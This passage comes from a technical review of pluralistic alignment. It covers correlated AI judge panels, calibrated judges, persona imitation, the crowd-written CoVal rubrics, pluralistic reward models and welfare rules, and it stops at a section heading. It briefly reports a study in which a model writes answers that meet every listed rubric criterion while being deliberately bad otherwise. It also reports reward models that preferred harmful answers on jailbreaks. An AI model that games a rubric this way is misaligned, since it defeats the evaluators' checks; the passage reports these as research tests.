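Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a milder problem in a panel of ten judges choosing the better of two answers. The panel consisted of five small open-weight models, each used with two prompts. The average correlation between judges was 0.206, which makes the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

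A panel with a higher effective number of judges can still give worse verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong models with five weak ones, the panel had an effective number of 3.83, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three strong models alone. The effective number is more useful as a warning about statistical tests. In up to 28% of their comparisons, a test that counted every vote as separate evidence found a significant difference between two sets of answers, but a test that counted each pair of answers once did not.

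### Why models can't stand in for people

The formula treats any departure from the reference label as an error, which makes sense for factual questions but not for questions of taste.

Nine AI judges with independent errors, each picking the majority's favorite answer 90% of the time, would have an effective number of nine, the best possible. They would typically vote about 8 to 1 whether 10% or 45% of people prefer the other answer, because the dissenting vote comes from a model's random error and doesn't reflect what the minority thinks.

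Kohli also compared the spread of the nine models' votes with the spread of the 100 human labels, using total variation distance, the share of votes that would have to change to make the two distributions match. The distance was 0.19 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.35 on the third where they agreed least. Some distance is unavoidable with only nine votes, but nine people drawn at random from an evenly divided crowd would differ from that crowd by about 0.14 on average, much less than the panel's 0.35 on the items where variety matters most.

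Disagreement within a panel of models gives some indication of which items people disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that models disagree with one another much more on texts that also divide human coders. In Kohli's data, the spread of the models' votes correlated modestly with the spread of people's votes, with a rank correlation of 0.30. A developer could reasonably use disagreement within a panel to choose which items to send to human raters, but not to estimate what those raters will say.

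### Separating a panel's consensus from its disagreements

If a developer does use a panel, a simple vote count throws away information about how its members differ. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, extend the Bradley–Terry model to keep it. For judge k and answers i and j:

log-odds of preferring i to j = sensitivity of k × (consensus score of i − consensus score of j) + (k's deviation for i − k's deviation for j)

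The consensus score is the average of all the judges' scores. Sensitivity measures how strongly a judge responds to differences in that average, much like the slope in an item response model. The deviations capture likes and dislikes that the consensus can't explain. To keep the deviations from accounting for all of the scores, the model assumes that they follow a few patterns shared across judges, average to zero over the panel, and are uncorrelated with the consensus scores. Under these assumptions, and with enough comparisons from each judge, the data determine every part of the model up to an arbitrary choice of sign.

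Yu and colleagues give an example with three judges, one coding expert and two generalists, who all have a sensitivity of 1. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus score | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Expert's deviation | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expert's score | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Each generalist's deviation | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
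| Each generalist's score | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

The expert prefers A to B, but the generalists prefer B. Across the panel, A wins only 31% of its comparisons with B, so a pooled model ranks B, the buggy answer, first and becomes more confident with more data. A model that let judges differ only in sensitivity would have the same problem, because sensitivity only scales the gap between two answers' scores by a positive number, which can't reverse their order. In the full model, the consensus is still B because it is the panel's average, but the model also shows where the expert disagrees.

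On three public datasets, this model predicted held-out comparisons with 65% to 76% accuracy, compared with 58% to 70% for a pooled Bradley–Terry model. On a fourth, private dataset, the gain was about one percentage point. One judge, GLM-4.5-Air, had the highest sensitivity but also unusually large deviations, so a developer who looked only at sensitivity would have picked one of the most idiosyncratic judges on the panel as the best.

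All the judges in these datasets were AI models, even in the dataset built from Chatbot Arena, a site best known for human votes. So the experiments show how AI judges differ from each other. The same equations could describe people, but the data would be harder to get. Yu and colleagues had hundreds or thousands of comparisons from each judge, repeatedly comparing the same 6 to 45 language models. A human rater usually supplies a few dozen comparisons, mostly of answers that no other rater will see.

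### Training a judge to predict the split

An AI judge could also report that 70% of people would prefer B, instead of just choosing B. Without special training, models are not very good at this. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Ni and colleagues in which language models were generally poor at predicting where people disagree.

Li and colleagues, the team behind *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to do it in two ways. If several people have rated each pair of answers, the judge can learn to write down the share who chose B. If each pair has only one rating, the judge can learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the Brier score:

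reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the judge's stated probability that B is preferred, and y is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 if the rater chose A. The judge is never shown a percentage, but its average reward is highest when p equals the share of raters who choose B. Suppose that share is 70%. A judge that outputs 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for an output of 0.5 and 0.70 for an output of 1. A reward for matching single verdicts would instead favor always answering "B".

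The researchers used two main measures. Mean squared error compares the judge's probability that answer B wins with B's actual share of the votes on each pair. Expected calibration error groups pairs to which the judge gave similar probabilities and checks whether B wins about that often within each group. Good calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful, because if the order of the answers is random, a judge that gives 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated.

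| Method | Gemma-2-9B: squared error | Gemma-2-9B: calibration error | Qwen-2.5-7B: squared error | Qwen-2.5-7B: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a probability after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Train on vote shares (5,000 prompts, 10 votes each) | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Train on single votes with the Brier reward (50,000 prompts) | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

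Training on single votes gave the lowest squared error for both models. It also made their verdicts more consistent when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Qwen gave the same verdict 90% of the time, up from 64% when it reasoned before giving a probability. So for a fixed number of votes, it seems better to collect one vote on many prompts than ten votes on a few. But temperature scaling, which only divides the judge's internal scores by one fitted number, did nearly as well on Gemma and was slightly better calibrated. It is probably the first thing to try for a quick improvement.

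The remaining errors are large. A squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the true split, but this noise can account for at most a third of the squared error.

The bigger problem is that an AI model cast the votes. Few datasets have enough human ratings per item, so Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, giving it a random persona for each vote. The trained judges therefore learned to predict how one model's votes vary across personas. This is a fair test of the training method, but it is weak evidence about how people's ratings vary, especially since real raters' profiles explain so little of how they rate. The only check against human ratings used 1,000 items, each rated by three experts, and scored the judges on the majority label. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward matched that label 73% of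 the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That is a good result for predicting a consensus, but it doesn't show whether the judge can predict when raters will disagree.

Even if a judge perfectly predicted how many raters take each side on every prompt, its predictions would not show who those raters are, or whether the same people are in the minority on the next prompt.

### Imitating one rater at a time

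An AI judge can try to imitate individuals to keep track of who prefers what. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model examples of one person's past judgments in its prompt and asked how that person would judge a new pair of answers. The model first predicted whether the person would have a preference, and then which answer they would prefer.

The researchers recruited 32 trained annotators. Each judged 100 pairs for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, choosing A, B or neutral, for 4,200 judgments in total. For each person and task, the researchers set aside 40 judgments as possible examples and tested on the other 60. They also recorded what the annotators clicked on and how long they looked at it. Afterward, the annotators watched replays of their own sessions and explained their reasoning aloud.

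With no examples, the models correctly predicted a person's judgment 45.2% of the time on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness, where random guessing would get 33%. Averaged over every combination of model, number of examples and type of data, PersonaJudge raised these figures by only 2.8 and 1.4 points. The configuration the researchers recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet given eight examples with the spoken explanations, reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, gains of 9.9 and 5.8 points.

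Accuracy mostly stopped improving after four examples, so the method needs few judgments per person. The explanations mattered more than the number of examples, but they took roughly five times as long to collect as the click data, which usually made predictions worse.

Some of the gain came from using the annotator's own examples. When He and colleagues swapped in examples from a different annotator, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. However, PersonaJudge did not clearly beat the much simpler method of always guessing the person's most frequent label. It was 1.9 points less accurate on harmlessness and 4.2 points more accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant.

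The results are weakest where imitation would be most valuable. Annotators departed from the consensus label on 20% to 23% of items, and PersonaJudge gave the person's actual label on 36% to 37% of those. A judge that always follows the consensus would score zero on these items, as He and colleagues point out, but one that picked among the three labels at random would score 33%. People who often disagreed with others were also harder to imitate overall, as were people who often chose "neutral".

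Part of the shortfall may come from annotators' own inconsistency. No one in the study judged the same pair twice, so we don't know how well a perfect imitation could do. If annotators would repeat their own label only 70% of the time, 58% is a respectable result.

### CoVal: criteria written by a crowd

An AI judge can also represent people by following a rubric that they write. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI with the participants whose rankings OpenAI had earlier compared with those of its Model Spec ranker. One prompt was about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy.

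After ranking the four answers to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (an answer should avoid this) to +10 (an answer should do this). They could also add their own criteria, which nobody else saw or rated. Language models filtered out entries that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

OpenAI released the criteria in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all of them, including those that conflict, with about 15 criteria per prompt from about 17 people. To produce the summary version, CoVal-core, language models, with human review, rewrote every criterion as something to do, merged duplicates, and kept up to four of the highest-rated criteria that were compatible with one another. About 95% of prompts have four.

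One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version includes separate criteria for avoiding moral or religious commentary unless asked, giving relevant Islamic context, and pointing out patriarchal power dynamics. The core version calls for a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality, and simple analogies, but omits the Islamic context. In another prompt, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants on average favored both a clear moral objection and a neutral, nonjudgmental tone, but the core version contains neither.

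So the core version discards minority requests and some popular ones that clash. The remaining criteria can still favor one side of a disagreement. For a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", one core criterion is to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, and another is to keep a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions. Many people would endorse the first, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs would not, and it is hard to see how an answer could fully satisfy both criteria. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

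### Why the full and core versions score alike

To compare answers, each version has to produce a number. The core score is the share of its criteria that an answer meets. In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and the total is then divided by the highest achievable score. If 16 people give a criterion an average of +6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12. If one person writes a criterion and rates it +10, it contributes 10, so a single enthusiast can count for nearly as much as 16 moderate supporters. But if eight people rate a criterion +8 and eight rate it −8, its average is zero and it contributes nothing. The full dataset preserves that conflict, and the score erases it.

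Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions of the score on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 raters, 297 of whom were new. Both versions predicted which of two answers an individual would prefer a little over 60% of the time. The full version matched the crowd's average ranking on 75% of pairs, and the core version on 76%. The two versions agreed on about 90% of pairs.

The gap between 60% and 75% is about what we would expect if people disagree. Suppose 70% of raters side with the majority on every pair. A score that matches the majority on 75% of pairs then matches an individual

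0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

or 60% of the time.

The discarded criteria may still matter, despite the nearly equal scores. Raters in this test saw three answers per prompt: the crowd's earlier favorite, a rewrite of it that added criteria from the full version, and a rewrite meant only to be more helpful and clear. Because all three came from the same starting point, they probably differed little on the questions that divide people. The averaging in the full score also reduces the influence of contested criteria. And the test pooled everyone's choices, so a criterion that improved predictions for a small group would hardly change the result.

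The original study somewhat supports this explanation. Its four answers came from a model instructed to express different viewpoints, and the scores matched the crowd's ordering on only 61% of pairs for the full version and 58% for the core. Both figures are lower even though the same participants had written the criteria after seeing those answers, which should have made prediction easier. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two studies are hard to compare because the answers differed so much. Still, a crowd's rubric seems to work better for choosing between versions of one answer than between opposing answers.

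The criteria have a practical advantage over a bare score because people can read them and argue about them. Someone who thinks the criterion about same-sex relationships is out of place can delete it and see whether the ranking of models changes. Rubrics that AI models write are just as readable, but their variety comes from the model. For example, *Many Voices, One Reward* has a model write criteria in five roles, including a user, an educator and a linguist. This may cover more aspects of an answer, but it doesn't involve asking actual educators what they want.

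Any short rubric is also easy to game once it becomes a training target. *Many Voices, One Reward* tests this by having a model write answers that meet every listed criterion but are deliberately bad in every way the list doesn't mention. Four core criteria leave out many of the ways an answer can be bad. A long list has a different problem, since meeting all 15 criteria on a typical prompt could require a very long answer. Hitzig and colleagues recommend CoVal mainly for diagnosis and controlled experiments.

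They also suggest reporting scores separately for subgroups, which would make better use of the full version than a single average does. A researcher could score answers once for the people who wanted religious context and once for those who didn't. This would be difficult with only about 17 participants per prompt. A view held by 10% of the population would have one or two supporters on a typical prompt, and none on about one prompt in six.

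## How reward models can represent several tastes

CoVal has too few participants per prompt to score answers for a small group. But a reward model combines choices across thousands of prompts, so it could learn a taste that only one or two people show on any given prompt. To represent that taste alongside others, it has to output more than one number per answer. The main designs for these pluralistic reward models require different information about raters.

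| Design | Information about raters | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | None | A spread of scores for each answer |
| Mixture with a group for each rater | Which comparisons came from the same person | One reward function per group |
| Mixture with weights for each prompt | None at first, then a few comparisons with context | Several reward functions and their weights on each prompt |
| Low-rank | Which comparisons came from the same person | Shared reward functions and each person's weights on them |
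| Variational or in-context | Several comparisons from the same person | A reward function inferred from those examples |
| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | The share of raters who chose each answer | A weighted set of reward functions |

### A spread of scores for each answer

The distributional reward models of Siththaranjan and colleagues come in two versions. One assumes that an answer's scores follow a bell curve and predicts its mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

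P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The other version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can also represent an answer that people either love or hate.

Suppose answer A's scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while answer B's have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A wins 63% of comparisons, but the lowest 1% of its scores fall below −5, while the lowest 1% of B's fall below only −0.2. A developer who wants to avoid answers that some people detest could rank answers by the 1st percentile of their scores and choose B.

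Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on the data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, where the pooled model preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of jailbreaks. Without the low-percentile rule, the version with evenly spaced scores did worse, preferring the harmful answer on 32.1%. Ranking by the first percentile cut this to 13.4% and left its accuracy on helpfulness unchanged at 66.2%, two points below the pooled model's. So the improvement came from the ranking rule, which a model with a single score per answer cannot apply.

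The spread can also warn a developer that raters followed different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within answers)

For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 on the harmlessness ratings, but 0.53 on the two combined.

These models treat the scores of two answers as independent, which loses information about who likes what. For example, half the raters might score two long answers 3 and 3.5, while the other half, who dislike long answers, score them −3 and −2.5. Everyone prefers the second answer, but a model that draws the two scores independently gives the second answer only a 75% chance of winning, because it sometimes pairs one group's 3 for the first answer with the other group's −2.5 for the second.

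Another problem with the bell-curve version is that comparisons alone can't determine its means and standard deviations, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows. Adding 10 to every mean changes no predicted choice, and neither does tripling every mean and every standard deviation. Raters compare answers only within a prompt, so the multiplier could even differ from prompt to prompt. A standard deviation of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show that people disagree more about the first prompt.

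Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two "anchor" labels for single answers, which record whether an answer's quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one:

P(score above threshold) = Φ((μ − threshold) / σ)

Two thresholds give two equations, which can be solved for the mean and standard deviation. With thresholds at 0 and 2, if 84% of raters place an answer above 0 and 50% place it above 2, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 2. If 98% place it above 0 instead, the mean is still 2, but the standard deviation is about 1.

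The algebra is sound, but the anchor labels in the experiments came from other reward models or AI judges. When one AI score per answer determines both labels, the labels contain no disagreement between people, and the fitted spread partly measures how hard that score is to predict. Having several people judge whether each answer is acceptable or good would fit the theory better.

### Mixtures of reward functions

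A distributional model may predict that 30% of people dislike an answer, but not whether the same people will dislike the next one. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, keep track of this by sorting raters into groups. The developer chooses the number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and repeats two steps:

1. For each rater, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to all of that rater's choices. Assign the rater to the model with the highest product.
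2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the raters assigned to it.

If one model gives a rater's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the products are 0.34 and 0.09, so the rater joins the first model's group. This is a "hard" form of expectation-maximization. The ordinary form would give the rater a 79% probability of belonging to that group if the groups were equally large. Hard assignment is simpler, but it puts a rater entirely in one group even when there is only a single comparison, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49.

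In a test, GPT-4 simulated 60 raters, with instructions to prefer certain kinds of answer. By the fourth round, the loop had put every rater in the correct group. This was an easy case because the two groups were the same size and the developer knew there were two.

The tastes of small groups are harder to represent. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an experiment from the MaxMin-RLHF paper in which a majority wants positive film reviews and a minority wants concise ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority nearly as well as the majority only once the minority made up about 20% of the population. One reason is that the bound on the error of a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the group's number of comparisons, so a group with a ninth as much data as another can have about three times the error. A training rule designed to protect the smaller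 group then relies on a poor estimate of that group's preferences.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the weights in the mixture depend on the prompt instead of the rater:

P(A preferred to B) = w₁ × P₁(A preferred to B) + … + w_K × P_K(A preferred to B)

Each P is a Bradley–Terry probability under one of K reward functions. A small network called a router sets the weights w, which add up to 1, based on the prompt. For example, it might give most of the weight to a function that rewards precision when the prompt is a coding question, and to one that rewards style when the prompt asks for a poem. A penalty during training discourages the router from giving all the weight to one function.

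MiCRo needs no rater IDs because it treats every comparison separately. One person's comparisons can therefore fall under different functions, so the functions represent ways of judging answers rather than groups of people. For two of the three training datasets, Shen and colleagues created preferences from ratings on separate criteria, then removed the pairs on which all criteria agreed. Recovering those criteria doesn't show that the method could recover groups of people from anonymous comparisons, since such comparisons are often not enough to identify the groups.

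To adapt to a user, MiCRo takes a few comparisons that come with context, such as an instruction about what the user wants, and updates the weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × p^(1/τ)

Here p is the probability a reward function gave to the user's choice, and τ controls how fast the weights change. For example, two functions start with equal weights, and one gives the user's choice a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3. With τ = 1, the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25, as in Bayes' rule, and with τ = 0.5 they are 0.9 and 0.1. The router then learns to predict these weights from the prompt and context, so it can handle contexts it hasn't seen. The reward functions stay fixed, so this step can't add a taste that none of them represents.

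### Personal weights on shared reward functions

Sorting people into groups suits a population with distinct camps. The five-country survey of chatbot preferences instead found people spread around a single peak, which fits better with a model that gives each person a position of their own. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, borrow such a model from recommender systems:

reward for person i = w_i1 × R₁ + … + w_iK × R_K

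Everyone shares the same reward functions R, but each person has their own weights w. LoRe requires the weights to be at least zero and to add up to 1. If R₁ scores answers A and B at 2 and 0, and R₂ scores them at 0 and 1, a person with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 prefers A by 1.4 to 0.3. A person with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 prefers B by 0.8 to 0.4.

LoRe fits the shared functions and everyone's weights together, using the Bradley–Terry loss. For a new person, it keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights, which needs much less data than fitting a separate reward function. LoRe describes each answer with 4,096 numbers, so a separate linear function would need 4,096 coefficients per person, while a model with ten shared functions needs only ten weights per person.

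Mukherjee and colleagues apply the same idea to small groups. The model learns the shared functions from everyone's comparisons, so the small group's own data only has to determine its weights. This works if the group's taste is a blend of the shared functions. If only that group cares about, say, religious context, the model must also learn a function for it from the group's few comparisons.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, by Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), describes three weaknesses of low-rank models. The first is that LoRe doesn't allow negative weights. If its only shared function rewards length, LoRe has to predict that everyone prefers longer answers, and it needs another function to represent people who prefer shorter ones. In a simulated population with opposed tastes, LoRe correctly predicted 51% of held-out comparisons with one function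 and 89% with two. A version that allowed negative weights reached 89% with one.

Low-rank models can also memorize their training data. On comparisons from 200 people in Community Alignment, LoRe fitted 99.5% of the training comparisons but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones. Eight functions shared across people still have about 33,000 coefficients, probably more than the number of training comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues write each person's weights as a population average plus a personal deviation and penalize large values of both parts. Their version fitted 72.5% of the training comparisons and predicted 67% of the held-out ones.

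Finally, the shared functions may have no meaning of their own. A person whose reward is 3 × detail + 1 × warmth also has a reward of

2 × (detail + warmth) + 1 × (detail − warmth)

A model whose functions are "detail" and "warmth" makes the same predictions as one whose functions are their sum and difference, with the weights adjusted to match. A developer can interpret a person's total reward function, but shouldn't name one component and conclude that people differ on it. LoRe's limits on the weights rule out some of these equivalent models, but allowing negative weights brings them back.

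PAL, a variant that Bose and colleagues compare with LoRe, gives each person an ideal point and scores answers higher the closer they are to it. This can represent someone who wants about 200 words, whereas a reward that is linear in length can only favor longer or shorter answers. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes another variant, which learns shared directions without rater IDs and finds a new user's weights from their replies to a few questions. The paper concerns physical control tasks rather than chatbots.

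### Inferring a taste from examples

LoRe has to fit new weights for each new person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a network to do this step. The network, called an encoder, reads several comparisons by one person and outputs a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that represents the person's taste. The reward model scores each answer given z. Training maximizes

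average log-probability of the person's choices given z − KL(distribution of z, prior)

The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed starting distribution. It discourages the encoder from giving each training rater an isolated code, which would make it hard to infer codes for new people. The method needs no demographic data and no retraining for a new user. Because the encoder also outputs a measure of its uncertainty, the system can choose the questions whose answers would be most informative about the person.

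Rewards may have very different scales for different people. One person's might range from −1 to 1 and another's from −50 to 50, and a single language model trained on both would mostly learn to satisfy the second person. Poddar and colleagues use a classification method that keeps rewards within bounds. This makes training more stable, but it can't show whether the second person really cares more.

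An in-context model takes a person's past comparisons as part of its input and predicts their next choice, so it needs no separate encoder. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simple model of this kind can stay wrong about some people however many examples it is given.

The model codes each of a person's choices as +1 or −1, multiplies it by the difference in features between the two answers, and averages the results. It then applies a fixed linear transformation to estimate the person's weights. Suppose the only feature is length and the answers in every pair differ by one unit. Someone whose weight on length is 1 picks the longer answer 73% of the time, for an average of 0.46. Someone with a weight of 4 picks it 98% of the time, for an average of 0.96, which is only about twice as large. A multiplier that gives the first person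 the correct weight of 1 gives the second a weight of about 2.1, so the model predicts that the second person picks the longer answer 89% of the time.

Sun and colleagues describe adaptation from binary choices as impossible even for expressive models, but their proof covers only a single layer with linear attention. In the length example, replacing the fixed multiplier with a curved function would recover both weights exactly. The result therefore shows a limit of simple in-context models, not of binary choices in general. They propose recording response times, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. This could work for short answers, but for long ones the response time may mostly reflect how long they take to read.

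### Matching vote shares without rater identities

All the methods that learn a person's taste need several comparisons from that person. The method in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) needs only the share of raters who preferred each answer. It learns a weighted set of reward functions, called an ensemble. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the weighted share of functions that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A.

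Here is an ensemble of three functions:

| Function | Weight | Ranking | Prefers A to B | Prefers B to C | Prefers A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A, B, C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 30% | B, C, A | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | 20% | C, A, B | Yes | No | No |
| Weighted share | | | 70% | 80% | 50% |

If 70% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 50% prefer A to C, this ensemble is perfectly calibrated. The measure of error is the average of

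(share of functions − share of people)²

over all pairs. It is zero here, while function 1 alone would have an error of (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.127. A pooled Bradley–Terry model couldn't match these shares either. Score gaps that give 70% for A over B and 80% for B over C add up to a gap that gives 90% for A over C, when only 50% of people prefer A. With only one pair per prompt, though, a pooled model could match the share on each pair by adjusting the gap.

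Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error the developer will accept. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so they build an approximate ensemble by adding one reward model at a time. Each new model learns to predict the part of the vote shares that the existing ensemble misses, and the procedure then readjusts all the weights.

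The functions in a calibrated ensemble need not correspond to real people. Suppose half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if the two rankings were A, C, B and B, C, A. But B is nobody's favorite in the first population and the favorite of half the people in the second. An ensemble trained on pairwise votes from one population could therefore learn the other population's rankings and still match the votes. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only to reproduce the vote shares.

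They also show how to remove functions that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. This protects against extreme functions that fit the data by accident, but it may also remove functions that accurately model a small group.

### Choosing what to do with the learned tastes

A model of several tastes does not determine which answer to give. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same mechanism can serve different objectives, so developers have to choose the objective separately. For example, *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes an earlier method by Zhong and colleagues that learns a reward function for each party and then trains one shared policy under a utilitarian, egalitarian or Nash welfare rule.

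Suppose a mixture model has learned the tastes of two groups. Assume for now that the two groups' scores are comparable and that a score of zero means the group finds the answer worthless.

| Answer | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Average | Worst-off group | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **7.0** | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 4 | **6.5** |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | **6** | 6.0 |
| D | 1 | 9 | 3.4 | 1 | 1.9 |

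Averaging the scores, weighted by group size, selects A, which is worthless to the minority. The worst-off rule ranks answers by the lower of their two scores and selects C. The Nash rule multiplies the two scores, each raised to the power of its group's share (8^0.7 × 4^0.3 = 6.5 for answer B), and selects B. It allows some inequality but excludes any answer that is worthless to one group. Matching the answer to the user gives A to the majority and D to the minority, for an average score of 9.7.

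MaxMin-RLHF uses the worst-off rule. In each round of training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model toward that group's reward function, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. *MPO* (2025) shows that the worst-off rule is closely related to maximizing a weighted sum. In the table, a weighted sum would also choose C if the majority's weight were between 37.5% and 50% instead of 70%. So the rule in effect gives the minority more than its share of the weight, and the scores determine how much more.

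The choice also depends on the units and zero points of the scores, which comparisons don't determine. The worst-off rule is sensitive to both. Multiplying all the minority's scores by 10 would change the average rule's choice from A to D but leave the Nash rule's choice at B. A developer who fits a separate reward model to each group should therefore put the models on a common scale before applying the worst-off rule, for example by asking each group which answers are barely acceptable.

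Averaging exactly opposed tastes can cancel them out and leave no training signal. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a training method for such cases. On math problems with four reward functions that each rewarded a different answer length, the trained model produced answers of all four lengths and was as accurate overall as a model trained in the ordinary way.

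Another option is to train a separate policy for each reward function. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use these policies. The system can show the user several answers or merge them into one consensus statement. It can pick the policy that best fits a preference the user has stated. It can also choose a policy at random, in proportion to its weight. In the table, random choice would give everyone A 70% of the time and D 30% of the time. Outputs would vary across the population, but the minority would get an average score of only 2.7, less than half of what C gives them.

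The representation limits which of these rules a developer can use. A distributional model of the two groups could supply the average and low percentiles, but it couldn't match answers to users, because it doesn't record who gave the low scores. A calibrated ensemble could supply several answers or choose among them at random, but would need information from the user to pick the right policy. Low-rank and variational models are designed to match answers to users. Training a separate policy for every user would cost too much. In simulated control tasks, Poddar and colleagues instead train one policy that takes z as an input, though in their language experiments they train only reward models. For language models, Bose and colleagues point to methods that train one language model per shared reward function and blend them according to the user's weights.

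Matching gives the highest scores in the table, but those scores measure only how much each group likes its answers. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly because extreme personalization could reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers. For highly contested or sensitive questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views.

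## Training experiments: does modeling raters help on real data?

A reward model that can represent many tastes may still predict people's choices no better than a pooled one. Researchers can test this by training both on the same ratings and comparing their accuracy on choices held out from training. Many of these tests use simulated raters, so they show only whether a method can find differences in taste that the researchers built in. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, two of the three benchmarks construct each user's preferences from measures of answer quality, and in the third each "user" is a combination of existing reward models.

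### Simulated minorities

Simulation is useful for studying sample size because researchers can change a group's size and keep everything else the same. Mukherjee and colleagues varied group size in this way to compare two methods. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group and trains for the worst-off group. Their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, learns features from everyone's comparisons. In one task, a majority wanted concise film reviews and a minority mostly wanted positive ones. In the other, a majority mostly wanted short solutions to school math problems, and a minority mostly wanted solutions that proceed through guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score for the trained model's answers. Training with the groups' true reward functions would give 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on math.

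| Minority's share | Film reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Film reviews: SharedRep-RLHF | Math: MaxMin-RLHF | Math: SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF served the minority better than MaxMin-RLHF at every minority size. On math, it did much better when the minority made up 10% of the population or less, but MaxMin-RLHF overtook it at 15%. A group with enough data of its own has less need for what can be learned from other groups' data. The finding that MaxMin-RLHF needs a minority of about 20% came from a single version of the film review task, so it isn't a general threshold. MaxMin-RLHF also scored lower on math with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority. A shortage of data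 can't explain that, so some of these differences probably come from chance variation between runs.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

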